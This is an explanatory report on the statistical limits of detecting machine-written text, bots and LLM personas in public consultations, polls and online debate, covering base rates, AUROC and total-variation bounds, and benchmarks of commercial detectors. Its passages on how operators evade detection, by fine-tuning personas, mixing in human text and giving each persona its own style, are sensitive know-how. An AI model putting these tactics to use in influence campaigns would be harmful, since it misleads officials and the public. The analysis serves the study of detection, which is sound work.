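# Statistical limits on detecting machine-generated participation in public deliberation

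## What there is to detect: machine text, automated accounts, false identities, coordination and influence

Public deliberation is the exchange of views through which people form opinions about public affairs and advise those who govern them. Much of it takes place online, in official consultations, social media, discussion forums and opinion polls. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write contributions to all of these, and other software can submit them automatically. Platforms, public bodies and researchers try to establish how much of a debate comes from machines. There are statistical limits on how well they can do this, and those limits depend on what they are trying to detect.

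In the United States, federal agencies generally have to publish draft regulations and consider the public's comments. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, collected 42.3 million such comments, which 44 agencies received between 2016 and 2026. A single proceeding on internet regulation in 2017 drew 25 million. Agencies owe a response to significant arguments however many people make them, and they sometimes borrow a commenter's words. Where Spangher and colleagues could match a comment to a provision that the agency had modified, a language model classed the comment's wording as directly taken up in about 11% of cases; for newly added provisions the figure was 26%. Shared wording does not prove that the comment caused the change. Still, one well-argued comment from an invented person could have more influence in this setting than ten thousand copies of a slogan. The number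 of comments matters too, because staff have to process them and campaigners cite the total.

In a poll, each respondent represents part of the population, so false respondents shift the result directly. Suppose a sample of 1,000 contains 50 bots (accounts or respondents run by software) that all give the same answer. If the other 950 respondents are evenly split, the result becomes 52.5% against 47.5%. Social media and forums have no official count, but the number of posts, replies and likes affects what the platform shows to others and which view readers think is common.

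### Five properties

The phrase "AI bots" can mean five things. Machine-written text is text that a language model wrote entirely or mostly, though the person who sends it may be genuine. Automated operation means that software runs the account or fills in the form, regardless of who or what wrote the text. For example, a council's labelled bot that posts notices written by staff is only automated. A participant has a false identity if they do not exist or are not who they claim to be. A resident who writes a single objection by hand under an invented name has a false identity, even though no machine is involved.

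Coordination is joint action by several participants or accounts, whether open or secret. Residents' associations and trade unions have always done it. Influence is a change in what a public thinks, in what people believe others think, or in an official decision. A hundred thousand invented commenters may have no influence, while one engineer who sends a signed letter pointing out an error in a draft rule may have a good deal.

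Most of the worry is about combinations. An LLM persona, an invented participant whose messages a large language model writes, combines machine text with a false identity. Sockpuppets are false identities that one person or organisation runs at the same time. The operator is whoever controls a set of bots, sockpuppets or personas. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour means accounts working together under false identities to mislead people about who they are, and it does not require AI. Population-level influence is a change that an operator's campaign causes in a public's opinions or in an official decision.

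Each property requires different evidence. Machine-written text may be detectable from its wording, and automation from the timing of an account's activity or the devices behind it. Coordination can be detected only by comparing accounts. Establishing a false identity usually requires checking the participant against a record outside the debate, and establishing influence requires knowing what the public or officials would have thought otherwise.

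### Hard cases

The five cases below show that these properties can occur separately. The table has no column for influence because the description of a case doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind.

| Case | Machine-written text | Automated operation | False identity | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A citizen has a chatbot draft a sincere comment | Yes | No | No | No |
| A paid human runs ten sockpuppets | No | No | Yes | Yes |
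| A bot poses as a respondent and only ticks boxes | No | Yes | Yes | Only if it is one of several |
| Members of a real campaign send the same letter | No | No | No | Yes |
| An authorised software agent files for a real person | Often | Yes | No | No |

The paid human passes any test for machine text and most tests for automation, but distorts a count of voices more than the citizen with the chatbot does, because one person is counted ten times. The box-ticking bot produces no text for a detector to analyze. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) make the same point about short fields and structured forms in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*. An AI agent's submission there may look identical to a human's, leaving only a rise in volume as a trace, and that rise has many other possible causes.

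Identical letters are the clearest sign of coordination, but they are innocent in a real campaign, where an advocacy group or industry coalition circulates a template and thousands of people send it in with few or no changes. Spangher and colleagues grouped near-identical comments from such campaigns and analysed one from each group. This keeps a template from dominating the analysis but does not show whether the signatories exist. A chatbot can also remove the duplicates by writing a differently worded letter for each member of the same honest campaign.

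RadicalxChange's *Building the Canals Before the Flood* describes a 2026 campaign to save a Sydney go-kart track whose lease was under threat. The track's operators appealed for help on social media, and their community, with the help of AI, made 3,682 submissions to the city council, almost all supporting the track. The previous record for a development application there was 800. The submissions totalled 345,000 words, or about 94 words each. An attack by LLM personas would also look like a sudden, one-sided surge containing machine-written text, but RadicalxChange attributes this one to the track's own supporters.

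The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that collects complaints about banks and lenders, already has to deal with authorised agents. Under federal law, its "consumers" include an agent or representative who acts for an individual. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), complaints rose from 1,657,600 in 2023 to 6,635,400 in 2025. The CFPB blames several groups and tools: credit repair firms that use the complaint process as a business tool, influencers who urge their followers to complain, businesses that dispute accurate entries in credit reports, and AI tools that may act as a person's agent. The important distinctions are whether the named person gave permission and whether the complaint repeats an earlier one, and neither can be judged from prose style. In 2025 companies returned about 63,200 complaints as the work of unauthorised third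 parties and about 302,200 as duplicates, although these figures rest on the companies' own reports, and one credit reporting agency accounted for more than 60% of each. Agents are also getting cheap. A columnist in Computer Weekly estimated that having an AI assistant write and submit an appeal against a British council-tax band costs about 12p.

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which oversees freedom-of-information requests, makes similar distinctions. The ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* states that a request does not become invalid merely because somebody used AI to write it. Whether requests made under pseudonyms, or by bots without human involvement, meet the legal requirements is treated as a separate question. The guidance also deals separately with campaigns, where an authority may consider refusing if a group uses AI to send a high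 volume of related requests. The ground for refusal is the burden of handling those requests, and everyone in the group may be real.

### Machine text from real people

Until recently, planning objections, letters to representatives and consultation responses took time and some expertise to write, which limited their number. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) describes this friction as a form of rationing that language models remove. Schmitz and colleagues call the result agentic flooding, in which AI agents cause a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a government service that substantially strains the service. They count ordinary chatbots as agents.

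They searched for cases in 13 areas of government in 12 countries, starting from 2,288 candidate services. They kept a case only if AI could plausibly have made the requests easier, demand had changed in a way consistent with that, and an official or a reputable outside source had attributed the change to AI. That left 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions. In 87% of them, the mechanism was text that language models had made easy to produce, and in almost all cases people handled the rest of the process themselves. Most cases involved ordinary users acting in good faith. A few were organised campaigns, including mass challenges to entries on American voter rolls.

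As Schmitz and colleagues make clear, the collection cannot show how common flooding is or how much of it AI caused. Some of the volumes began to rise before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. What officials notice is also biased, because they can see odd prose but not the software behind a completed form. The 87% may therefore reflect what people can spot as much as what is happening.

Studies of the texts themselves give firmer numbers. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) covers 687,241 consumer complaints and estimates that roughly 18% of the text in financial complaints was written with the help of language models by late 2024. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) reports that the share of US federal civil cases brought by plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.33% before ChatGPT's release to 16.94% after it. In a sample from two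 categories of case, 13.9% of the complaints that such plaintiffs wrote without a court template showed signs of AI drafting, beyond the rate at which the same measure flagged older complaints. The flagged complaints came disproportionately from people who had not appeared in the sample before, which makes it less likely that a few serial litigants produced them. Cohen-Sasson did not observe anyone using AI, and the study's design does not show that AI caused the rise.

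British evidence is less rigorous but points the same way. In November 2026 The Guardian interviewed Deborah Evans, who heads an association of local government lawyers; Syzov (2026) reports the interview in Ukrainian in *UK State Bodies Battle a Barrage of Chatbot-Generated Complaints*. Evans said that complaints to councils used to average about two pages and that most are now ten times as long. Council staff infer AI use from length, certain phrases and bullet points, but a person writing without AI might also produce these. *Generative complaints* gathered monthly figures from a dozen British complaints bodies, found a broad upward trend, and noted that none of the bodies seemed to have formally analysed AI's role in it.

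This evidence is enough to rule out machine text as a proxy for an illegitimate participant, though it gives no reliable figure for the share of real citizens who now write to public bodies with a chatbot. Suppose a consultation receives 10,000 comments, 100 from LLM personas and 9,900 from real people, a fifth of whom used a chatbot. A perfect text detector would flag 2,080 comments, 100 from personas and 1,980 from citizens, so fewer than one in twenty flagged comments would come from a persona. The detector would also miss every sockpuppet comment typed by a paid human.

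### What a flag is worth

Even a detector that could aim at the personas themselves would make mistakes, and four quantities help describe them. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of genuine human cases that it flags, and specificity is one minus this rate. Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of the whole population that are true cases. AUROC describes the detector's performance across all its possible settings.

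Take the 10,000 comments again, with 1% from LLM personas, and let the detector judge 95% of each kind correctly. It flags 95 of the 100 personas. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 people, which makes 495. Of its 590 flags, 95 are right, or about 16%. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, works through the same figures for student essays. In general, with prevalence *p*, sensitivity *s* and false-positive rate *f*:

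share of flags that are right = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The 95% is the detector's sensitivity, the chance that it flags a persona. An official looking at a flagged comment wants to know the chance that it came from a persona, which is 16% here and changes with prevalence even if the detector stays the same. In Schnell's other example, machines write half of the essays, and 95% of the same detector's flags are correct. The raw count is also misleading, because 590 flags in 10,000 comments suggest a prevalence of 5.9%, almost six times the true figure.

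For 95% of its flags to be right at a prevalence of 1%, with the same sensitivity, the detector could wrongly flag only 5 of the 9,900 people. That is a false-positive rate of about 0.05%, a hundredth of its current rate.

Most detectors give each text a score and flag those that score above a threshold the user chooses. Raising the threshold lowers both the false-positive rate and the sensitivity. AUROC, the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate, is the probability that the detector scores a random machine text above a random human one; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC does not depend on the prevalence of machine text, so a value close to 1 does not guarantee that most flags are right.

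In the example, if the scores of personas and of people follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that is right about 95% of each has an AUROC of about 0.99. Most readers would consider that nearly perfect, yet five out of six of its flags are wrong. Raising the threshold until it flags only 5 of the 9,900 people makes about 91% of the flags correct, but the detector then misses half of the personas. A better detector could move the two curves further apart, but only as far as people and personas differ in what it can observe. Statisticians express this difference as the total variation distance.

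## The best possible detector, for one text and for many

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much the texts a language model writes differ from those people write. For any set of possible texts, the model has some probability of writing a text in that set, and so does a person. TV is the largest difference between these two probabilities across all sets. It is 0 if the model is exactly as likely as a person to write any given text, and 1 if no text could come from both.

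Suppose a consultation form allows only three answers. People support the proposal 50% of the time, oppose it 30% of the time and express no view 20% of the time. The figures for a machine are 70%, 20% and 10%. The gap is widest for "support", at 20 percentage points, so TV is 0.2. Half the sum of the three differences (20, 10 and 10 points) is also 0.2.

### The limit for one text

A detector that knows these percentages exactly can do no better than guess the likelier source each time. It attributes "support" to the machine and the other two answers to people. This wrongly flags 50% of the people and misses 30% of the machine's answers, so if both send equal numbers of answers, the detector is wrong 40% of the time. The reasoning is the same for essays, although nobody could list the probabilities. If a person writes text *x* with probability *H*(*x*), a machine writes it with probability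 *M*(*x*), and the two sources are equally common, then

smallest average error = ½ × the sum over all texts of min(*H*(*x*), *M*(*x*)) = (1 − TV)/2

The sum in the middle is the overlap between the two distributions. As Schnell points out, the overlap depends on the two sources and on what the observer sees. A better algorithm can bring a real detector closer to the minimum error but never below it.

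The formula applies when half the texts come from machines. If only 1% do, a detector that flags nothing is wrong 1% of the time, and no rule makes fewer mistakes in the three-answer example. A "support" answer is 1.4 times as likely from a machine as from a person, but it would have to be more than 99 times as likely for flagging it to reduce mistakes.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned TV into a limit on AUROC, which does not depend on prevalence. The texts that a detector flags are themselves a collection, so the detector's sensitivity can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV. Sensitivity also cannot exceed 1. The area under the highest curve that these two constraints permit gives the limit:

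AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

At a TV of 0.2, the best possible AUROC is between 0.60 and 0.68, depending on the pair of sources. For any distribution of human writing, Sadasivan and colleagues construct a machine distribution that reaches the upper limit. In the three-answer example, the best AUROC is about 0.61.

The limit on sensitivity matters more in practice because officials must keep false accusations rare. At a TV of 0.2, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of people catches at most 21% of machine texts. If 100 of 10,000 comments come from LLM personas, it would flag 99 people and at most 21 personas. Catching 90% of machine texts at the same false-positive rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

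### Do machines converge on human writing?

All of this holds for any two distributions and does not establish how far apart human and machine writing are. The argument that detection must fail adds three premises: TV approaches zero as models improve, an operator can exploit that closeness, and the detector has only one text to work with. If all three hold, AUROC falls towards 0.5 however well the detector is engineered.

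Sadasivan and colleagues treat the convergence of models on human writing as an assumption. They acknowledge that it is very hard to test, because nobody can estimate the true TV between such huge distributions from a sample. They offer two pieces of evidence. First, they trained small neural networks on artificial three-token sequences (a token is a word or part of a word), where they could calculate TV exactly, and it fell as the networks grew. Second, they compared web text with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. To make the calculation feasible, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and recorded only each token's group. TV again fell as model size increased. But grouping tokens can only hide differences, not create them, so the estimated TV could fall even if the actual wording still differed greatly.

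*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) goes further, treating convergence on human text as the intended goal of training and detection as a passing phase. This view has some support. In their main training, language models learn to predict the next token of mostly human text, which reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the model's probabilities fit the true ones. By Pinsker's inequality, TV is at most the square root of half this divergence. But the divergence adds up over a passage, so guaranteeing a TV of 0.2 or less over 300 tokens would require reducing it to about 0.0003 per token.

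Developers then usually train the model further to be a helpful assistant, and a helpful answer need not resemble what a typical person would write, so a very capable model's prose can still be easy to recognise. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested detectors on documents averaging 751 words. The best detector caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts and flagged about 0.01% of the human ones. Since sensitivity minus the false-positive rate cannot exceed TV, the TV between the two sets of documents was at least about 0.97. Today's models have not converged on human writing when they write at this length without any attempt at disguise.

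Short texts give a detector less evidence. For *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues had nine models write one-sentence replies in the style of particular users of X, Bluesky and Reddit. Even after they adjusted the prompts and picked the most human-looking of 20 candidate replies, a classifier distinguished machine replies from human ones with 70–80% accuracy. When the two classes are equally common, an accuracy of *a* implies a TV of at least 2*a* − 1, here 0.4 to 0.6. Models trained further to follow instructions were easier to recognise than their base versions, and a model with 70 billion parameters wrote no more like a person than much smaller ones. All nine models are well behind current ones and most were small, so the study is weak evidence about how well the best models could imitate people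 if someone set out to make them do so.

### What an operator can do

An operator can make a model's writing more like people's by fine-tuning it, which means training it further for the task. *When Detection Fails* (2025) compares human tweets with tweets from ordinary and fine-tuned models. The ordinary models wrote longer tweets than people do, repeated words more and used too many hashtags. The fine-tuned models were closer to people on almost every linguistic feature. However, when Pagan and colleagues selected replies for being hard to detect, the replies were also further in meaning from what the real user had written. This matters little to an operator who only wants volume on one side of a debate, but more to one who needs each persona to make a specific point.

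So the premise about operators is better supported than the one about automatic convergence, at least for short posts. As a result, a detector can easily flag a citizen who pastes in a chatbot's draft without disguising it, but may miss an operator who uses a fine-tuned model.

### No single human distribution

The three-answer example treats "people" as one source with fixed habits. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, object that Sadasivan and colleagues rely on a single "monolithic" distribution of human writing. The theorem still holds, because it applies equally well to one person's writing or one group's. But the objection matters when the theorem is used to judge a real detector, which has to assess comments from a retired engineer, a teenager and someone writing in their third language without knowing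 who wrote which.

Schnell therefore replaces the two distributions with two families, one for the many kinds of human writing and one for the many combinations of model, prompt, settings and editing. Even if the TV between one member of each family is large, it may be small between another pair. Both families also change over time, as companies replace their models, users learn new prompts, and people who read a lot of machine prose may start to write like it. Validating a detector on student essays last year therefore doesn't guarantee that it will work on planning objections this year.

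Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, works out what this variety costs. Garland writes about students, but the algebra applies equally to commenters. Suppose that 10% of them write so much like the model that each is within a TV of 0.05 of its output, and that a detector catches 80% of machine texts. On those commenters its false-positive rate must be at least 0.80 − 0.05, or 75%, which alone amounts to 7.5% of all human commenters. In general, if a share *π* of people write within a distance *δ* of the model, a detector with sensitivity *s* has

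average false-positive rate ≥ *π*(*s* − *δ*)

Protecting every individual from false flags restricts the detector even more. If the total variation distance between the model's texts and those of the person who writes most like it is 0.05, and nobody may face more than a 1% risk of a false flag, the detector can catch at most 6% of machine texts. These limits would apply even if models never improved again, but only to detectors that see one text and know nothing else about its author. An observer who has earlier writing by the same person faces a different problem.

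Garland says that the 10% and the 0.05 are illustrations and that nobody has measured either quantity, but argues that an overlap of 5–20% is realistic at diverse universities. Desai and colleagues report that one detector, Pangram 4.1, caught 97% of machine texts and flagged none of 9,687 English documents by people. If one in a thousand of those documents had come from writers within 0.05 of the machine texts, the detector should have flagged about nine, so such close overlap was very rare in that collection. But the collection may not represent the people who answer consultations, and its documents were much longer than most comments. The submissions about the Sydney go-kart track averaged about 94 words, and at that length more people's writing may be hard to tell from a model's.

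### More texts from the same source

The remaining premise is that the detector sees only one text. This is often false on social media, where an account may have hundreds of posts. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) bases its reply to Sadasivan and colleagues on this point. If the distributions of human and machine text differ at all, a detector can tell which one an account's posts come from, given enough independent posts.

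The proof only needs counting. Imagine that the three-answer form comes round many times and that an account's answers are independent of each other. A person supports the proposal about 50 times in 100 and a machine about 70 times, so an observer can flag every account with more than 60 "support" answers. Chance may still push a person above 60 or a machine below it, but this becomes less likely as answers accumulate. With *n* texts and a distance of TV on each, a standard inequality for such counts gives

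average error ≤ exp(−*n* × TV²/2)

Halving TV therefore at worst quadruples the number of texts the observer needs. Chakraborty and colleagues state their theorem in notation that normally means "at least this many", but they prove that this many are enough. Some sources can be detected from far fewer texts. Suppose a machine writes exactly as people do, except that a fifth of its posts contain a phrase no person uses. TV is again 0.2, but after ten posts only about 11% of machine accounts have not used the phrase.

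The proof mistakenly assumes that the best detector always attains the AUROC limit, but for many pairs of sources its AUROC is lower. The conclusion still holds, because the best AUROC is always at least (1 + TV)/2 and so goes to 1 as the distance between whole sets of texts grows.

In a more typical case than either counting example, a detector's scores for human and machine posts follow bell curves with the same spread and averages half a standard deviation apart. TV is then about 0.2, and the best possible error on a single post is 40%. Averaging the scores of 25 independent posts reduces the spread by a factor of five, so the averages are 2.5 standard deviations apart and the error falls to 11%. With 100 posts, the error falls to 0.6%. If TV for a single post were only 0.02, reaching that error would take about 10,000 posts.

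Chakraborty and colleagues also tested this on real text. When they gave a simple classifier two passages from the same source instead of one, its AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. In theory, if scores follow a bell curve, a second independent passage would raise it only to about 0.81. The pairing probably also helped the classifier in another way, perhaps by giving it richer material to learn from.

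Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) ran a stronger test in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*. They produced machine text that imitates the styles of particular people, and it evaded all nine of their detectors when documents were tested one at a time. When they averaged the detectors' scores over several documents, five blog posts were enough to expose the imitation, while Reddit comments required about 50. The imitation had reduced the statistical distance between machine and human text but had not eliminated it.

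None of this helps much when each participant sends only one comment, as most people do in a consultation. An official could, however, write back with questions. Schnell notes that an interrogator who chooses each question based on the previous answer can do at least as well as one with a fixed list, and may draw out differences that were not in the original text.

### When an account's posts resemble each other

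The calculation for 100 posts assumed that each post brings fresh evidence. Real accounts have habits. A person who writes formally on Monday probably writes formally on Tuesday, and if formality raises the detector's score, it raises the score of every post. Suppose that the scores of any two posts from the same account have a correlation of 0.1, for people and machines alike. This is a weak relationship, barely visible in any single pair of posts. With correlation *r*, *n* posts carry as much evidence as

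*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. For 100 posts that comes to about 9.

| Posts from one account | Smallest error if posts are independent | Smallest error if they correlate at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 21% | 28% |
| 25 | 11% | 25% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 22% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 22% |

Averaging over an account's posts cancels the random variation between them, but not the account's habitual style. In this example, no number of posts from one account can carry more evidence than ten independent posts, and the error never drops below about 21%. More posts show the observer more precisely how the account writes. But some people habitually write like the machine and some machine personas habitually write like people, so knowing an account's style only partly indicates whether a machine is behind it.

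Sadasivan and colleagues objected that the texts are not independent, and Chakraborty and colleagues have a separate theorem for dependent texts. It divides an account's texts into groups and allows dependence only within each group. This is reasonable for someone who moves between many unrelated subjects, provided the groups stay small as the account grows. But if all the posts form one group, with a dependence of 0.1 on the theorem's own scale and a TV of 0.2, the number of posts required rises by one with every post collected, so the observer never has enough. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that detection is possible whenever TV is above zero, but their theorem does not support this for an account with a lasting habit.

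Dependence sometimes reduces accuracy less than this. Each word in a text depends heavily on the words before it, but longer texts are usually easier to classify. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) proves why this can happen. It uses one model to compute the surprisal (negative log-probability) of each token in a text that another model wrote. As the text gets longer, the average surprisal settles near a predictable value, and large deviations become exponentially rare. The influence of one word on later ones fades or averages out, whereas an account's habit shifts every post in the same direction.

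The 21% floor also depends on machine accounts differing from each other as much as people do. If an operator's personas all shared one habit while people varied as before, the smallest error after 100 posts would be just under 10% and would keep falling with more posts, because the personas' averages would cluster around a single value. An operator can avoid this by giving each persona its own lasting style. Good imitation of individual people therefore weakens the evidence by reducing the distance on each post and by making the remaining difference look like a personal quirk.

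An operator can also make detection harder by mixing in human material. Sadasivan and colleagues doubt that a bot's posts would all be unedited machine text. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) extends the counting argument to machine text with a human-like share *α*, which reduces the usable distance from TV to (1 − *α*) × TV. If half of the material is human-like, the observer needs four times as many independent pieces for the same guarantee.

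### Differences that no practical detector can find

The likelihood-ratio detector, which has the smallest error in all these calculations, compares the probability that a machine would write the text with the probability that a person would. The first probability is fairly easy to compute for a model whose inner workings are available, but nobody knows the second. Chakraborty and colleagues' proof that a good detector exists therefore does not show how to build one.

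Two sources are statistically indistinguishable if their TV is zero or negligibly small. No observer can then tell them apart from their texts, even with unlimited computing power. They are computationally indistinguishable if no program can tell them apart in a feasible time, even if they differ. The distinction matters for language models because they choose their words using a pseudorandom number generator, a program that expands a short starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. With a 64-bit seed, a model can give about 2 × 10^19 different answers to a fixed prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are around 10^470 possible texts of 100 tokens. A person is extremely unlikely to write one of the model's answers by chance, so the TV between the model and a person is almost 1, however human the prose sounds. An observer who knew the model and the prompt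 could in principle run every seed and look for a match.

Sadasivan and colleagues answer that no practical detector can do this. They define a computational version of TV, which counts only differences that an efficient program can detect, and show that it exceeds the TV for a truly random model by at most a negligible amount. Their AUROC limit therefore still applies to any efficient detector, provided the pseudorandom generator is good and the observer does not know the seed.

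A detector's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate is a lower bound on TV. A low value doesn't show that TV is small, because the detector may simply be poor. Desai and colleagues gave the same 860 documents to many models and asked who had written the prose. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 55%, while Claude Fable 5.2, from late 2026, scored 94%, so the documents contained evidence that GPT-4o missed.

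## How accurate text detectors are, and what evasion does to them

Nobody can calculate how likely a person is to write a given text, so working detectors rely on substitutes. Some measure how predictable the text is to a language model. Others are classifiers trained on examples of human and machine writing. People can also learn to recognise machine prose. *Decoding the AI Pen* (Abdali, Anarfi and colleagues, 2024) describes two further methods, watermarks and searches through stored model output, but these usually need help from whoever runs the model.

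### Predictability scores

A language model gives each token in a text a probability, based on the tokens before it. Suppose one writer chooses three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their surprisals are 1, 2 and 3 bits, an average of 2. Another writer replaces the middle token with one that has a probability of 1/100, which raises the average to about 3.5. Models mostly produce likely tokens, and people use unlikely ones more often, so a detector that uses this average flags texts where it is low.

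Log-rank, a variant of this score, uses each token's position in the model's list of likely next tokens. Binoculars, a stronger variant, compares how improbable the text is under two related models, which partly corrects for subjects that would make text improbable under any model. These methods need no labelled examples of machine text, but they do need a model whose probabilities the user can read, a threshold set on human writing, and a lot of text.

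How much text follows from the arithmetic of averages. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, derive the minimum length for a detector that averages a score over tokens. If the scores of human and machine tokens are equally variable, it is

*n* ≥ (1/*ρ*) × ((*a* + *b*)/*d*)²

Here *d* is the average gap between machine and human tokens, in standard deviations, and *ρ* is the share of tokens that count as independent evidence. The false-positive rate sets *a* (2.33 for a rate of 1%) and the sensitivity sets *b* (0.84 for 80%). At those rates, with a gap of 0.25 and a *ρ* of 0.54, the detector needs about 300 tokens. Halving the gap raises this to nearly 1,200.

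Janga and Zhan also tested real detectors on encyclopaedia articles, news and product reviews, and on machine versions written by two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. For each text length, they set the threshold so that the detector would wrongly flag about 5% of human texts. Binoculars caught 59% of machine texts at 200 tokens (about 150 words), 22% at 50 tokens and 11% at 10. A simple predictability score caught 36%, 10% and 4% at the same lengths. They estimate that the simple score would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80%.

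Using one threshold for every length makes detection less reliable. When Janga and Zhan applied the Binoculars threshold for 200 tokens to shorter passages, Binoculars flagged 17% of human texts at 50 tokens and 29% at 10. The simple score erred in the other direction, flagging only 1% of human texts at 10 tokens, because short texts give the model little context and so look more surprising. A false-positive rate measured on essays is therefore a poor guide to the rate on comments.

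### Trained classifiers

To build a classifier, a developer collects human and machine texts, often on matching subjects, and trains a neural network to tell them apart. Pangram, a company that sells such a detector, reports in its *Pangram Text Technical Report* (2024) that after the first round of training it searches for texts the classifier gets wrong, adds them to the training set and trains again. Human texts that look like machine prose are especially useful because the classifier learns from them which resemblances to ignore.

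*Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared predictability methods with trained classifiers on the same collection, covering 12 language models. Eight predictability methods were 62–73% accurate, while the best classifier, trained for the study on similar texts, was 98% accurate. But classifiers need training examples that resemble the texts they judge. An older one from OpenAI, trained on the output of GPT-2, was only 62% accurate.

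*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) was the first large independent test of commercial detectors on recent models. Jabarian and Imas took 1,992 human passages from before 2020, in six genres from restaurant reviews to novels, and had GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash write counterparts. Their headline error rates are a best case because they chose, for each detector and genre, the threshold that worked best on the test passages themselves. Pangram's threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, which no user could have known beforehand. Another detector, Originality.ai, missed at most 4% of Claude Opus 4's passages in any genre with tuned thresholds, but 37% overall with a fixed threshold of 0.5.

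In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors at their default settings on 495 human passages by 99 authors and 297 passages that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from basic prompts. The table shows Epoch AI's results beside those of Jabarian and Imas at the fixed threshold.

| Test | Average length | Detector | Human texts flagged | Plain machine texts missed |
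|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 80 to 970 words, by genre | Pangram | 0% | 1–3%, by model |
| Jabarian and Imas | 80 to 970 words, by genre | GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–3%, by model |
| Jabarian and Imas | 80 to 970 words, by genre | Originality.ai | 0.1% | 3–37%, by model |
| Epoch AI | About 500 words | Pangram | 0% | 0% |
| Epoch AI | About 500 words | GPTZero | 0% | 1% |
| Epoch AI | About 500 words | Originality.ai | 4% | 0.3% |

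Zero errors on a small sample is weak evidence that a detector is accurate. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts, but a detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of human texts would also pass that test about one time in twenty. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) provides much stronger evidence, from 20,100 web pages dating from a control period in which any flag is almost certainly a mistake. Pangram 4 flagged two of the pages. An open detector flagged 1,593, or about 8%, but neither of the two that Pangram flagged. The best product therefore hardly ever flags ordinary web prose written by people, but this result can't be generalized to other detectors.

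General-purpose chatbots now rival these products. The best of those Desai and colleagues tested matched Pangram without any special training. At standard prices, GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram 4.1. Chatbots also give reasons for their answers, though these can mislead. Claude Opus 5.5's explanations sometimes cited a date in the text as evidence that the text was older than language models. When they did so for texts that a machine had written from human ideas, its accuracy at identifying who wrote the prose fell from 80% to 35%.

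### Why short posts are the hard case

The detector Pangram requires at least 50 words. Pangram (2025) explains why with the word "delve", which appeared nearly 15 times as often in AI writing as in human writing in its data. If 1% of comments are machine-written and this word is the only clue, a comment containing it still has about an 87% chance of coming from a person. A page of prose may contain dozens of such clues, which together can show whether a person or a machine wrote it. A comment that reads "I oppose this development" contains none, since both people and machines write those words.

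Trained classifiers need less text than predictability scores do. Jabarian and Imas tested Pangram on Amazon reviews averaging about 80 words, with thresholds tuned to the test. It flagged 0.5% of the human-written reviews and missed at most 0.5% of the machine-written ones. On passages under 50 words, Pangram flagged up to 2.5% of human texts, depending on the genre, and GPTZero missed up to 20% of the machine-written restaurant reviews. These figures come from only about 160 human passages, too few to establish a false-positive rate below 1%.

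*Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) reports that every detector it covers became less accurate as essays shrank from 300 words to 50. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of Kazakh text, reports that a classifier with a standard threshold flagged 27% of 50-word human excerpts. Calibrating the threshold for that length reduced this to 1.5%, and the classifier still caught 79% of machine excerpts. Calibration can thus prevent most false accusations on short texts, but it also causes the classifier to miss more machine-generated ones.

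### Non-native writers and edited text

In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays that non-native speakers had written for a language test. As Schnell recounts, the average false-positive rate was 61.3%. All seven flagged 18 of the essays, and at least one flagged 89. Several early detectors relied directly or indirectly on how predictable a text is, and people writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and familiar constructions, which are more predictable. When ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the same essays, the rate fell to 11.6%, even though they now contained wording from a machine.

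The 61.3% figure is for detectors from 2023, and later results vary by detector. Schnell also reports that Jiang and colleagues built detectors for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, an American university admissions test, and found no disadvantage for non-native writers. According to its maker's model card, version 3.3 of Pangram's detector (Pangram, 2026) makes fewer false accusations against non-native writers than its predecessor, though an outside test would be stronger evidence.

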